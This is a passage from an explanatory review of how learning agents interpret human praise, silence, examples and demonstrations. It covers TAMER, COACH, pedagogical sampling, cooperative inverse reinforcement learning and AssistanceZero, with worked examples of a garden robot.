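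These results rule out the idea that most people teach as if the learner were a far-sighted reward maximizer. They are weaker evidence that people think of feedback as a message, because teaching as if the learner were a short-sighted maximizer would also explain them. With γ = 0, the robot on the last tile compares 1 for entering with −0.5 for stepping back, and enters. In their 2015 paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that a maximizer differs from a learner that reads feedback as a message only if the maximizer cares enough about future feedback. They had some evidence that people credit dogs with this much foresight. In the 2019 paper, 35 of the 39 teachers thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four words of praise to no feedback, a choice that makes no sense for a dog that considers only the next moment. But people who give that answer in a questionnaire may not think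 about it while teaching.

### Praise for being in the right place

The teachers in the first experiment meant different things by praise. When Ho and colleagues grouped them by their feedback on all the moves, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, roughly as a sign-reading agent would expect. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. The other eight fell into smaller groups. Misunderstanding the task explains little of the difference, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned going to the house when they described what they were about to teach.

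Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach the learner to stay on the path first and which direction to go later, or that they may have expected the learner to apply feedback on one path tile to the rest.

A reward maximizer does very badly with such a teacher. If every step on the path earns +1 in either direction, pacing back and forth forever is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. A simple sign reader also struggles, because it assumes that each tile has one correct move. When she praises both the step forward and the step back, the evidence for the two moves cancels out, and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

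A designer can deal with this by changing the set of policies the agent considers. One of the sign readers in the experiments considered all 2,592 possible policies for the yard. The other considered only the 398 that would be best under some assignment of −1, 0 or +1 to each tile, so in effect it was inferring which places the teacher valued. Teachers had less success with this agent because it first took praise on the path to mean that the path itself was valuable, which they then had to correct. It might do better in a larger yard, where places of the same kind recur. An agent could also consider both hypotheses and choose between them by how the teacher reacts to a backward step along the path, since only a teacher who is judging places would praise that step.

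### Predicting the teacher's judgement

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, avoids loops by ignoring future feedback. It builds a model of the teacher's judgements and then chooses the action with the best predicted judgement, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of ways to guide an agent with additional or substitute rewards.

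To build the model, TAMER must first work out which action a press refers to. Suppose the designer assumes that people take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, with all delays in that range equally likely. The robot makes a move every 0.4 seconds, and its owner presses "bad" 0.2 seconds after the end of its latest completed move. That move takes up two thirds of the range and the move before it takes up the other third, so the robot divides the credit between them in those proportions. It adds up its predictions for the two moves, weighted by their credit, and compares the total with the actual press. It then adjusts both predictions to reduce the difference, with the larger adjustment going to the latest move.

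On the last tile before the house, a trained TAMER agent predicts +1 for entering and −0.5 for stepping back, so it enters. A Q-learner with γ = 0 would do the same. The method also works with large neural networks. In 2018, Deep TAMER learned tasks directly from screen images after short sessions of human feedback.

TAMER assumes that the teacher takes the future into account for the agent. The owner has to see that going up the left side of the yard is a good move because of where it leads, and praise it at once. If she waits until the robot reaches the door, the agent learns nothing about the earlier tiles. Ho and colleagues point out that an agent with this short horizon can't generalize usefully to future actions. If the owner moved the door, a robot with the door as its goal could plan a new route, but a TAMER agent would need new judgements along the way. The method also fails when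 the assumed delay is wrong, or when the teacher praises the agent for where it is and the agent predicts the same judgement for a step forward and a step back.

TAMER also assumes that a given move always deserves the same judgement, and this assumption is the one that later researchers challenged.

### Judging an action against the agent's usual behaviour

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) after finding that people judge a decision partly by how the agent has been behaving. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), the COACH researchers established this by tracking feedback from people who watched agents follow good, average or bad policies prepared in advance. Such teachers praise improvement and criticize decline, much as a parent might cheer a toddler's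 first steps but ignore the same steps a year later.

The algorithm treats this kind of feedback as an estimate of the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

advantage of a in s = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the value of following the current policy from state s. Suppose that, on the last tile before the house, entering is worth 1, stepping back 0.6 and turning into the garden 0.2. A robot that picks moves at random averages 0.6, so the advantages are +0.4, 0 and −0.4. Later the robot enters 90% of the time and makes each of the other moves 5% of the time. If we keep the values of the moves unchanged for simplicity, its average is now 0.94 and the advantages are +0.06, −0.34 and −0.74. The teacher now barely praises the robot for entering, and she criticizes the step back, which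 she used to let pass.

COACH belongs to a family of algorithms with two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. In COACH, the teacher replaces the critic. After each press, the agent adjusts the numbers θ (theta) that define its policy π:

new θ = θ + α·f·∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s. Praise moves θ in that direction, punishment moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. To allow for the teacher's reaction time, the agent applies each press to the action it took a fixed number of steps earlier. The original researchers used a delay of six steps, or 0.2 seconds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which applied COACH to deep networks, used a delay of one step, or just over a second.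 The right delay depends on both the task and the teachers, so designers can't just copy it from one system to another.

If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change would improve. Real feedback only partly fits this assumption. The teachers in Ho and colleagues' study gave less praise as the dog improved, as COACH predicts. But when a dog has been perfect for seven days, its usual moves have an advantage of zero, and people were still giving feedback of 0.43. In the basic algorithm this extra praise does little harm, because it only reinforces moves the agent already makes almost every time.

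Constant praise can do more harm when the agent keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions that lets one press affect all of them. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH with a trace converges when the feedback equals the advantage. The proof relies on later advantages averaging out to zero, so that they don't bias the credit given to earlier actions, but constant praise doesn't average out. Suppose the owner gives the fixed rewards of the garden example and the trace fades to 0.9 of its strength at each step. An agent that starts pacing on the last tile will eventually credit its first step back with a total of 2.1, compared with 1 for entering, and the loop returns. A designer planning to use a long trace should therefore first check that teachers' praise fades.

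### What silence means

People often give no feedback, and the algorithms above make different assumptions about what that silence means. The sign reader that Ho and colleagues used learns nothing from it, and COACH makes no adjustment. A Q-learner treats silence as a reward of zero, which is higher than expected if the agent predicted punishment and lower than expected if it predicted praise.

Loftin and colleagues published a method in 2014 that tries to learn from a teacher's silence by considering what kind of teacher she is. Some teachers mainly praise right actions and say nothing about mistakes, while others mainly correct mistakes and say nothing when all is well. The method describes each teacher by how likely she is to stay silent after a right action and after a wrong one, and it allows for occasional slips.

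Suppose the owner praises 80% of right moves and scolds only 20% of wrong ones, so she is silent after 20% of right moves and 80% of wrong ones. If the robot considered a move equally likely to be right or wrong, it should conclude from her silence that the move is 80% likely to be wrong. With an owner who has the opposite habits, it should conclude that the move is 80% likely to be right. If she comments on both kinds of move equally often, her silence carries no information.

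The agent can estimate the teacher's habits together with the target policy, by favouring combinations of the two that make the whole record of praise, scolding and silence most probable. If the owner praises nine moves and scolds none while the robot is still moving almost at random, she probably rarely scolds, and the robot can count her silences as mild criticism.

The method fails when silence has another cause. Suppose the owner who mainly praises looks at her phone half the time. She is now silent after 60% of right moves and 90% of wrong ones, so a move followed by silence is only 60% likely to be wrong. An agent that still assumes 80% will read too much into each silence. Teachers' habits also change during a session. The most troublesome change is the gradual withdrawal of praise. If the owner stops praising the robot because it has mastered the path, an agent that learned her habits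 on the first day will conclude from her silence that it is doing everything wrong. A designer can reduce this risk by letting the agent re-estimate the teacher's habits from recent feedback, and by giving silence less weight on actions that she has already praised many times.

### How far ahead people expect the agent to look

People may simply have a short-sighted learner in mind. Chuang and colleagues tested this directly in the 2021 version of their study by varying the discount factor and seeing which agents people could teach. They used their row of four tiles, where the dog starts one step from its door. The 305 people in the analysis each trained three dogs of the same type, with up to 40 steps for each dog.

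| Agent | Share of dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 56% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 51% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 42% |
| Sign reader | 35% |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 28% |

An ideal teacher would need 11 steps on average for any of these dogs. Participants did significantly better with γ = 0 than with γ = 0.9, and the results for values in between followed the expected order. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume a learner gives most weight to immediate feedback, though such a learner may also be easier to predict. When participants succeeded, they took 17 to 19 steps, with no significant difference between dogs.

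More surprisingly, the Q-learner with γ = 0 was also significantly easier to teach than the sign reader, which appears to contradict Ho and colleagues. Both agents ignore future feedback, so neither would fall into a loop. But they differ in how quickly new feedback replaces old, which matters in this task because the teacher has to undo her first lesson, in which she rewarded the dog for walking away from home.

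Suppose she has rewarded a step to the left three times with +1 and now punishes it with −1. The sign reader in effect keeps a running total, which falls from 3 to 2, so it still prefers left. She needs three punishments in all to make it indifferent. The Q-learner had a learning rate of 0.9, so a single punishment takes its entry for left from 0.999 to −0.8, and it then prefers right, which is still at 0. Chuang and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of changing the sign reader's learned preference.

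Their earlier version of the study supports this explanation. In 2020, Chuang and colleagues also tested an agent that averaged all the feedback it had received for each move. It is equivalent to a Q-learner with γ = 0 whose learning rate drops with every visit, so it has the same short horizon but a longer memory. People succeeded with only about 26% of these dogs, compared with about half of those that had γ = 0 and a constant learning rate of 0.9. A lack of information doesn't seem to explain most participants' difficulties, since people who could preview how each reward would change the dog's table were no more likely to succeed.

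The 2020 paper's conclusion that people prefer learners with a high learning rate is plausible, but only the comparison with the averaging agent supports it, because all the ordinary Q-learners had the same rate of 0.9. In the 2021 version, Chuang and colleagues argue that the learning rate doesn't affect teaching at all. This is true of their sign reader, where the rate just rescales the total, but not of Q-learning in general. With a rate of 0.1 in the example above, the entry for left would be 0.27 after three rewards and still 0.14 after the punishment, and the dog would need three punishments before it preferred right. Nobody in either study taught a Q-learner like that, so the effect of the learning rate on human teachers remains an open question.

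The two research groups therefore disagree less than it seems. The reward maximizers failed in Ho and colleagues' yard because they looked too far ahead, while the sign reader failed in Chuang and colleagues' row of tiles because it was too slow to revise what it had learned. An agent taught by people should probably avoid both faults, for example by reading feedback as a sign but giving recent feedback more weight. The drawback is that one mistaken press can then undo a correct lesson.

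### Choosing an interpretation for a working system

The choice matters a great deal when the teacher comments on individual steps and the agent can retrace them, as most household robots can, because the agent can then go back for more praise. In that case, the evidence is against adding the teacher's praise and punishment to an ordinary reward that the agent maximizes over the long term. The choice matters little when each judgement covers a complete attempt and the attempt then ends.

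Many agents also have a programmed reward, which does require a long horizon. The designer can keep the two apart, and a method from 2013 called policy shaping shows how. For each action in each state, the agent counts how many more times the teacher has called it right than wrong. If this difference is n and each press is correct with probability C, the probability that the action is right is

Cⁿ / (Cⁿ + (1 − C)ⁿ)

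With C = 0.8, one "good" press gives an 80% probability that the action is right, and two more "good" presses than "bad" give 94%, while one of each cancel out. The agent combines these probabilities with those that its own rewards suggest. Praise can then steer the robot around the flowers, which potential-based shaping could not do, without the agent treating praise as a reward to collect. The method assumes that C stays constant and that the teacher's errors are independent. A teacher who praises the agent for where it is, rather than for what it did, makes the same error on every path tile, so more presses will not correct it.

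Whichever method designers choose, they can test it on recorded feedback before relying on it. They look for stretches in which the agent returned to an earlier state and add up the feedback the teacher gave during each one. If many of the totals are positive, an agent that maximizes the feedback is likely to loop.

The evidence for such precautions still comes mainly from agents with small tables. Deep TAMER and the deep version of COACH show that people can train neural networks with evaluative feedback, but there still seems to be no direct comparison in which people teach deep networks that differ only in how they interpret praise. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, still relies on the 2013 and 2017 papers for the idea that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. It leaves open whether the same confusion makes other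 training methods unstable when their signals depend on the agent's current competence.

The result of such a comparison is hard to predict. A neural network applies what it learns on one path tile to others that look similar, as the teachers who praised places may have expected. This could make their feedback more useful to a sign reader, but it could also let a reward maximizer that has found one rewarding loop find others throughout the house.

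## Learning from examples and demonstrations chosen in order to teach

The buttons in the previous section let the owner judge what the robot had already done. She can also choose examples for it, by pointing out a place it must avoid or by walking a route while it watches. The designer again has to decide how much the robot should infer from them. A literal learner treats an example as if nobody had chosen it to teach. A pedagogic learner assumes the owner chose it to teach, so it also draws conclusions from the examples she could have shown but didn't.

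### What a helpful choice reveals

Suppose the owner has one of two rules in mind. Under rule A, only the flowerbed is off-limits. Under rule B, the newly sown grass is off-limits too. The robot assigns the two rules equal probability until the owner points to the flowerbed.

A literal learner assumes that she picked at random from the places her rule covers. She would then point to the flowerbed every time under rule A but only half the time under rule B, so the probability of rule A rises from 50% to 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 67%. If she hadn't picked a place, but had only shouted when the robot happened to drive into the flowers, the shout would be equally likely under both rules and the probability would stay at 50%.

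A helpful owner chooses with the learner's conclusion in mind. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, call this pedagogical sampling and describe it with a pair of equations, one for the teacher and one for the learner:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here d is the example, h is the rule, and P(h) is the probability the learner assigns to the rule before seeing the example. The teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right rule, and α (not the learning rate here) sets how strongly she does so. At α = 0 she picks at random from the true examples. Shafto and colleagues used α = 1 throughout.

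The two equations depend on each other, so we start with the literal learner and work upwards. If it sees the flowerbed, it gives rule B a probability of 1/3. If it sees the grass, it gives rule B a probability of 1, because rule A doesn't cover the grass. An owner with rule B in mind picks between the two places in proportion to these probabilities, so she points to the flowerbed a quarter of the time. With rule A in mind, she can only point to the flowerbed. A learner that expects this behaviour and sees her point to the flowerbed gives rule A a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%.

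An owner who expects the learner to be 80% sure of rule A has even less reason to point to the flowerbed when teaching rule B. A learner who knows this should be 86% sure of rule A. Repeating the reasoning raises that to 89%, and further repetition moves it towards certainty. Shafto and colleagues predict that learners end up at the point where further repetition changes nothing, though they stress that people may get there without consciously going through the steps.

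The pedagogic robot's stronger conclusion is right only if the owner chose her example to teach. Suppose that crossing the grass gains the robot 1 point if the grass is allowed and loses it 3 if it isn't. The literal robot puts the probability that the grass is allowed at 67%. Crossing would lose it a third of a point on average, so it keeps off. The pedagogic robot crosses, because it puts the probability at 80% and expects to gain 0.2 points on average. But if the owner picked the flowerbed at random, the correct probability was 67%, and the pedagogic robot will be wrong to cross one time in three.

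### How people choose examples and read them

Shafto and colleagues tested their equations on three kinds of concept. In the first experiment, 18 students saw a rectangle and clicked on two points to help someone else find it. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners, and 97% of the outside points were close to the edge. A learner who knows that a teacher picked the points can make a confident guess from two opposite corners, whereas a learner who sees random points would have to wait for six particular ones to be certain of the rectangle.

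Learners did seem to know what such choices implied. When the researchers told students that a teacher had chosen two points inside a rectangle, the students drew rectangles with those points in the corners. Students who chose the points themselves did not, but they also controlled where the points went, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of having a teacher.

The second experiment separates the two. Twenty-eight people each picked three out of 27 lines to teach someone how long such lines usually are, and nearly half picked a short, a medium and a long one. Another 84 people then saw three lines and judged which other lengths belonged to the same category. Some saw lines a teacher had picked, and others saw lines drawn at random. In each group, the researchers told some people the truth about how the lines were chosen and told others the opposite. People who believed a teacher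 had picked the lines generalized less broadly. The narrowest judgements came from people who mistook random lines for a teacher's choices, which is the same mistake the robot made with the grass.

In the third experiment, 86 students taught or learned which of three events caused the others. The teachers' choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or above for every causal structure. The learners matched the model less closely. Those who had just taught showed all four of the effects it predicted, while those who had only been learners showed two. So people can draw these inferences, but they do it more reliably after teaching.

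*Pedagogical learning* (2017) moved from these small, tidy concepts to a harder one, regular expressions, which are patterns that programmers use to search text. People taught them by giving strings that did or didn't match. The paper reports that helpful examples came in clusters, so each example depended on the ones before it and the order carried information. Most learning algorithms assume instead that examples are drawn independently. As a proof of concept, the paper extends an existing algorithm to account for how people pick examples.

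An agent that learns by trial and error may also explore too little if it assumes that a demonstration was chosen to teach. Shafto and colleagues mention related work in which preschool children explored a toy less after a knowledgeable teacher demonstrated it than after someone unfamiliar with the toy showed them the same thing. The children apparently concluded that the teacher would have shown them anything else there was to find. A robot that made the same assumption about its owner's tour of the yard would be less likely to find a gate she had forgotten to mention than a robot that didn't.

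### Natural pedagogy

In their 2009 theory of natural pedagogy, Csibra and Gergely proposed that when an adult makes eye contact with a child or calls the child's name, the child expects to learn something general about a kind of thing, not only about the object in front of them. This differs from the effect described so far, in which teaching changes what the learner thinks about how someone chose the examples.

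Shafto and colleagues describe the best-known evidence, an experiment with ten-month-old infants. An adult repeatedly hides a toy under container A, calling the infant's name and looking back and forth between the infant and the container. Then the adult hides the toy under container B in full view. Infants of this age tend to keep searching under A, but they did so significantly less when the adult gave no such signals. The natural pedagogy account is that the signals taught the infants that container A is "for toys". A simpler explanation is that the signals drew more attention to container A and so strengthened the habit of reaching for it.

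Critics also dispute the theory's account of where teaching comes from. In *The cultural evolution of teaching*, Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023) challenge the broader view that human teaching is an instinct, centred on reading minds and shaped by genetic evolution. They argue that it is a product of culture. A designer can leave this question open, because adults who grew up in a culture with schools will bring the same expectations to a robot either way. But if teaching habits are cultural, an algorithm tuned on American students may fit people elsewhere less well.

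The two effects can oppose each other. Pedagogical sampling leads the robot to narrower conclusions, since the owner would have pointed to the grass if she had meant it. Natural pedagogy leads it to broader ones, because she is presumably telling it about flowerbeds in general, including next year's. Shafto and colleagues suggest treating the second effect as a change in P(h), the learner's starting probabilities. If the owner's eye contact makes the robot initially consider rule B twice as likely as rule A, the calculation above gives rule A a probability of 60% instead of 80%.

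### Showing a task and just doing it

A demonstration is a series of examples, each of which also has consequences for the person giving it. Ho, Littman and colleagues studied how people handle this in *Showing versus doing* (2016). In their second experiment, which Milli and Dragan reanalysed in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), 60 people moved through grids of tiles to a goal worth 10 points. The other tiles were orange, purple or cyan. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, giving eight possible combinations, and participants knew which one applied.

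One group earned money only for their own points. The other group learned that another person would watch their walk and then cross a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points too. People in the second group were more likely to visit several safe colours on the way to the goal and to go back and forth over safe tiles.

The usual algorithm for learning from demonstrations, inverse reinforcement learning, would misread such walks. It assumes that the demonstrator simply tries to do well, with occasional mistakes:

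P(a | s, r) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

Here r is the reward function the demonstrator has in mind, Q(s, a) is the value of action a under it, and τ (tau) sets how often she makes mistakes. If this algorithm could also consider positive rewards for colours, it might infer from her detours that she likes orange tiles. An agent that just copied her moves would learn to take the detours too.

To describe people who mean to teach, Ho and colleagues added a bonus to the demonstrator's reward for every step that raises a literal learner's belief in the true reward function:

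reward for teaching = r + κ × (belief after the step − belief before it)

At first the learner gives each of the eight combinations a probability of 1/8. If it concluded from a step onto an orange tile that orange is safe, its belief in the true combination would rise to 1/4. With κ (kappa) set at 10, that step would earn a bonus of 1.25 points, which can justify a longer route. The formula also makes sense of the back-and-forth, because one step onto orange could have been a slip, but a second makes that less likely.

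*Communication in Action*, a 2021 follow-up by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, developed this into a general account of two kinds of planning, one to change the world and the other to change what an observer believes about it. It also covers demonstrations of how things work, not only of what they are worth.

A pedagogic learner uses the same formula in reverse. Milli and Dragan illustrate this with a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, somebody who is just going home is as likely to cross it as to use the pavement, whereas somebody who is teaching deliberately crosses it. So when the owner stays on the pavement, a literal robot infers that grass is probably off-limits, and a pedagogic robot infers this with near certainty. If she was just going home, the pedagogic robot may permanently avoid grass that it is allowed to walk on.

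### Teachers who follow simple rules

Everything above assumes that a teacher works out what the learner will conclude, which takes effort and may not be necessary. *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* (2026), a review of the origins of teaching, argues that traditional theories confuse the function of teaching with how teachers achieve it, and so overlook simple rules like those some animals use to teach.

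Harootonian and colleagues looked for such rules in people, in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*. Mentalizing means reasoning about what is in someone else's mind. Nature Human Behaviour accepted the paper in July 2026, according to Niv Lab's *July 2026* (2026). *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes the task in detail and gives it to language models. Most of the models behaved like teachers who reason about the learner.

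The teacher sees a complete map of places connected by one-way links, with points at each place. A learner travels from top to bottom and collects the points on its way. It knows what each place is worth but only some of the links, and it takes the best route it knows. After seeing that route, the teacher can reveal one link, and she should pick the one that would most improve the learner's next trip.

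Suppose a learner can go from the start to A (1 point) or B (2 points). A leads to C (9) or E (3), and B leads to D (15). The learner goes through A to E and earns 4 points. It can use the link from B to D only if it already knows how to get to B, but a teacher in a hurry might reveal that link because B and D are together worth the most.

A teacher who reasons about the learner would infer that it doesn't know the link from A to C, because it stood at A and passed up 9 points. Revealing that link will certainly raise its earnings from 4 to 10, a gain of 6. The learner also can't know both links on the route through B, or it would have gone that way for 17 points. That leaves three equally likely cases: it knows only the first link, only the second, or neither. Revealing the link from B to D helps only in the first case, so it gains 13 points with a probability of 1/3, or about 4.3 on average.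 The link from A to C is therefore the better one to teach, although the places it connects are worth less.

In the first experiment of *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, each participant taught 40 such learners on 20 different maps and their mirror images, without finding out how the learners did afterwards. The distribution of participants' average scores had two peaks. The higher peak fits teachers who reason about the learner, and the lower one fits teachers who use shortcuts such as picking the link between the most valuable places. The researchers also compared each person's choices with several models and again found clear individual differences.

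In the second experiment, people used reasoning or shortcuts depending on the environment. In the third, they had 15 practice lessons on five maps and their mirror images, followed by five test maps on which the shortcut was misleading. People for whom the shortcut had worked throughout practice relied on it more and did worse on the test than those for whom it had failed.

Other participants in the third experiment had to mark three links before each practice lesson. Those who marked links that the learner might not know taught better, and the improvement lasted into the test, when they were no longer asked to mark anything. Those who marked links to valuable places used the shortcut more. Either exercise removed the effect of the kind of practice maps they had seen. So at least some people who use a shortcut can reason about the learner, and do so when reminded.

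A pedagogic learner would do badly with a teacher who uses the shortcut. When she reveals the link from B to D, the learner should consider why she did not mention C, and may conclude that there is no way from A to C. It would do better to treat the link only as a fact about the map.

### A goal that only the person knows

Roboticists have built the idea of a helpful teacher into the definition of the robot's task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the person and the robot as two players in a game who receive the same reward. The definition of the game includes the states of the world, each player's possible actions, how those actions change the state, and a discount factor. The reward function has a parameter θ, which stands for what the person wants and which only the person observes.

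In the garden, θ could be the owner's choice between rule A and rule B. She points to the grass because the robot will then keep off it and both will score better. The robot pays attention for the same reason, so neither has to be instructed to teach or learn. Her best action in the cooperative game depends on how the robot will interpret it, whereas in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning she acts as if alone and the robot infers the reasons for her actions.

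Finding the best pair of strategies is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced it to a standard problem with one decision maker, an imaginary coordinator that can't see the whole state. Because the coordinator doesn't know θ, it has to give the person a plan that specifies an action for every possible θ. With four actions and the eight reward functions of the coloured grid, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 such plans for a single step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided searching through all these plans by using the fact that the person knows θ and everything the robot knows. The person's best action can therefore be computed separately for each θ, which takes roughly 8 × 4 = 32 comparisons in this example. In the larger games they could now solve, the simulated person taught, and the robot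 interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

The same update allows for people who aren't perfectly rational. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), by Fisac and colleagues, uses this to include a model of human teaching from cognitive science. At every step, the person chooses actions partly to inform the robot, and the robot interprets them assuming they were chosen that way. Fisac and colleagues call the result a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, which is much the same idea as the fixed point of the two equations above, extended to a task with many steps.

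Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more than one such equilibrium. The owner could tap the fence once for "keep off the grass" and twice for "the grass is fine", or the other way round. Either code works perfectly if she and the robot both use it. Shafto and colleagues choose between equilibria by starting from random choice and working upwards, but a real owner may start elsewhere. Fisac and colleagues also note that even the reduced problem is intractable in general.

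### When the robot is wrong about the person

The cooperative game yields its best results when both players keep to their parts. Milli and Dragan asked what happens when they don't. The grass example already contains the answer for one simple case. If we average over the two rules, the robot's gain per walk is:

| | Owner picks at random | Owner picks helpfully |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 0 | 0 |
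| Pedagogic robot | −0.25 | 0.125 |

The literal robot never crosses the grass, while the pedagogic robot crosses it whenever the owner points to the flowerbed. Crossing gains 1 under rule A, which applies half the time, and loses 3 under rule B. Under rule B, a helpful owner points to the flowerbed only a quarter of the time, while a random owner does so half the time.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four results always fall in this order, whatever the task, as long as person and robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, the pairs are:

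1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pedagogic robot

Neighbouring pairs can tie, as the two pairs with the literal robot do here. The proof compares each pair with the next. The first pair does at least as well as the second because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second does at least as well as the third because a person who teaches the literal robot does no worse with it than one who doesn't. The third does at least as well as the fourth because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. The proof doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational, only that her attempts to teach don't make the results worse.

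The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but it isn't necessarily the better choice, because the theorem doesn't compare how much the robot could gain from the pedagogic assumption with how much it could lose. In the table, the loss is twice the gain, so the assumption helps on average only if more than two thirds of owners are helpful. If the penalty for ruined grass were 2.2 instead of 3, the pedagogic robot would gain 0.225 with a helpful owner and lose only 0.05 with a random one. A designer who expected even a fifth of owners to be helpful would then do better with the pedagogic robot.

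The case for the literal robot therefore depends on how people behave. Milli and Dragan gave the 60 people's walks over the coloured tiles to both kinds of robot and counted how often each robot identified the right combination of safe colours. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just walking than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching, though that difference was not significant. This test favoured the pedagogic robot, because its model of people used settings that earlier researchers had chosen to match such demonstrations.

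The pedagogic robot did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so real teachers must deviate from the model in some way that matters. One deviation is that some of them don't really teach. The literal model better described 30% of the people who had been asked to show the task, which fits well with the two peaks in the graph experiments. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal robot at 90%, so the mixture explains only part of its failure with real people. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to other, unidentified deviations.

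A model that better predicts how people teach does not necessarily help a robot learn from them. A blend of the literal and pedagogic models predicted people's steps much better than either alone, yet a robot that used the blend was no better at working out which colours were safe. Milli and Dragan prove that this can happen with an example, adapted here to the garden. Suppose that owners who allow walking on the grass crossed it twice and took the path once, while owners who forbid it took the path twice and made a wide detour four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. A second model swaps the frequencies of the path and the detour for owners who forbid walking on the grass, so it predicts walks less accurately.

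Suppose an owner takes the path, and the robot starts out treating grass as equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. With the first model, a path walk is equally likely under either rule, so the robot learns nothing. With the second, a path walk is twice as likely if grass is forbidden, so the robot infers that grass is probably forbidden, as it was in two of the three recorded path walks. The second model is worse at predicting people's actions, but it gives the better answer here because its error happens to offset another error, which was starting from even odds in a yard where grass was usually forbidden. A designer who only checks how well a model predicts people's actions would miss this.

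### Building houses with people

The experiments above had small grids and no more than eight possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the cooperative game, more generally called an assistance game, to a much larger problem. In its version of the building game Minecraft, a person sees the plan of a house as a transparent overlay, and an assistant that can't see the plan helps build the house. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block that either of them places or removes, and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

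PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing in this game. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it mainly learned not to place any. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning. A neural network predicts, from the game so far, which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. The assistant then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as a chess program does.

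The assistant has to train with a simulated person, so its designers must decide how that person behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions. Those that simply maximized reward predicted real people's actions badly and built houses much too fast, and the assistants that trained with them did worst when paired with other simulated people. The best version combined planning with imitation of five real people, who had built houses in 18 recorded sessions, half of them with help from an experienced player. With this approach, the designers don't have to choose between a literal and a pedagogic simulated person, because it would have picked up some of any teaching the five people did through what they built first.

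Sixteen people then built the same house several times, alone and with three different assistants, without knowing which assistant was which. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they corrected AssistanceZero by removing one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others with the same fault.

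The comparison somewhat favors AssistanceZero, because its rival had only the few recorded sessions with a human helper to imitate in its final stage of training. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include an assistant trained with RLHF, which they considered hard to apply here because it is difficult to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful. The study also measured assistance rather than teaching. By building, the person showed the agent the plan of the current house, but the next house would have a new plan. Still, the study is good evidence that an agent can infer a complicated goal from an untrained person's ordinary actions without a theory of how people teach.

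### When to assume that the person is teaching

An agent that learns from recordings of people going about their business should clearly take their actions literally, as attempts to do the task rather than to teach it. The choice is harder when users know that the agent is learning. Even then, taking their examples literally is a good starting point, because many people in these experiments used a shortcut or just did the task.

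A designer who wants the extra speed of a pedagogic learner can test for it first. The designer assigns a few dozen people a goal to teach, so that the right answer is known. A literal learner and a pedagogic learner then infer the goal from the same lessons, and the designer compares how often each gets it right, not how well each predicts the next step. The designer should also measure how serious the mistakes are, since a pedagogic learner is more confident when it is wrong. A compromise between the two learners is also possible. With α = 0.5 in the flowerbed example, the robot's confidence in rule A would be 73%, between the literal 67% and the pedagogic 80%, and it would keep off in the version where ruined grass carries a penalty of 3.

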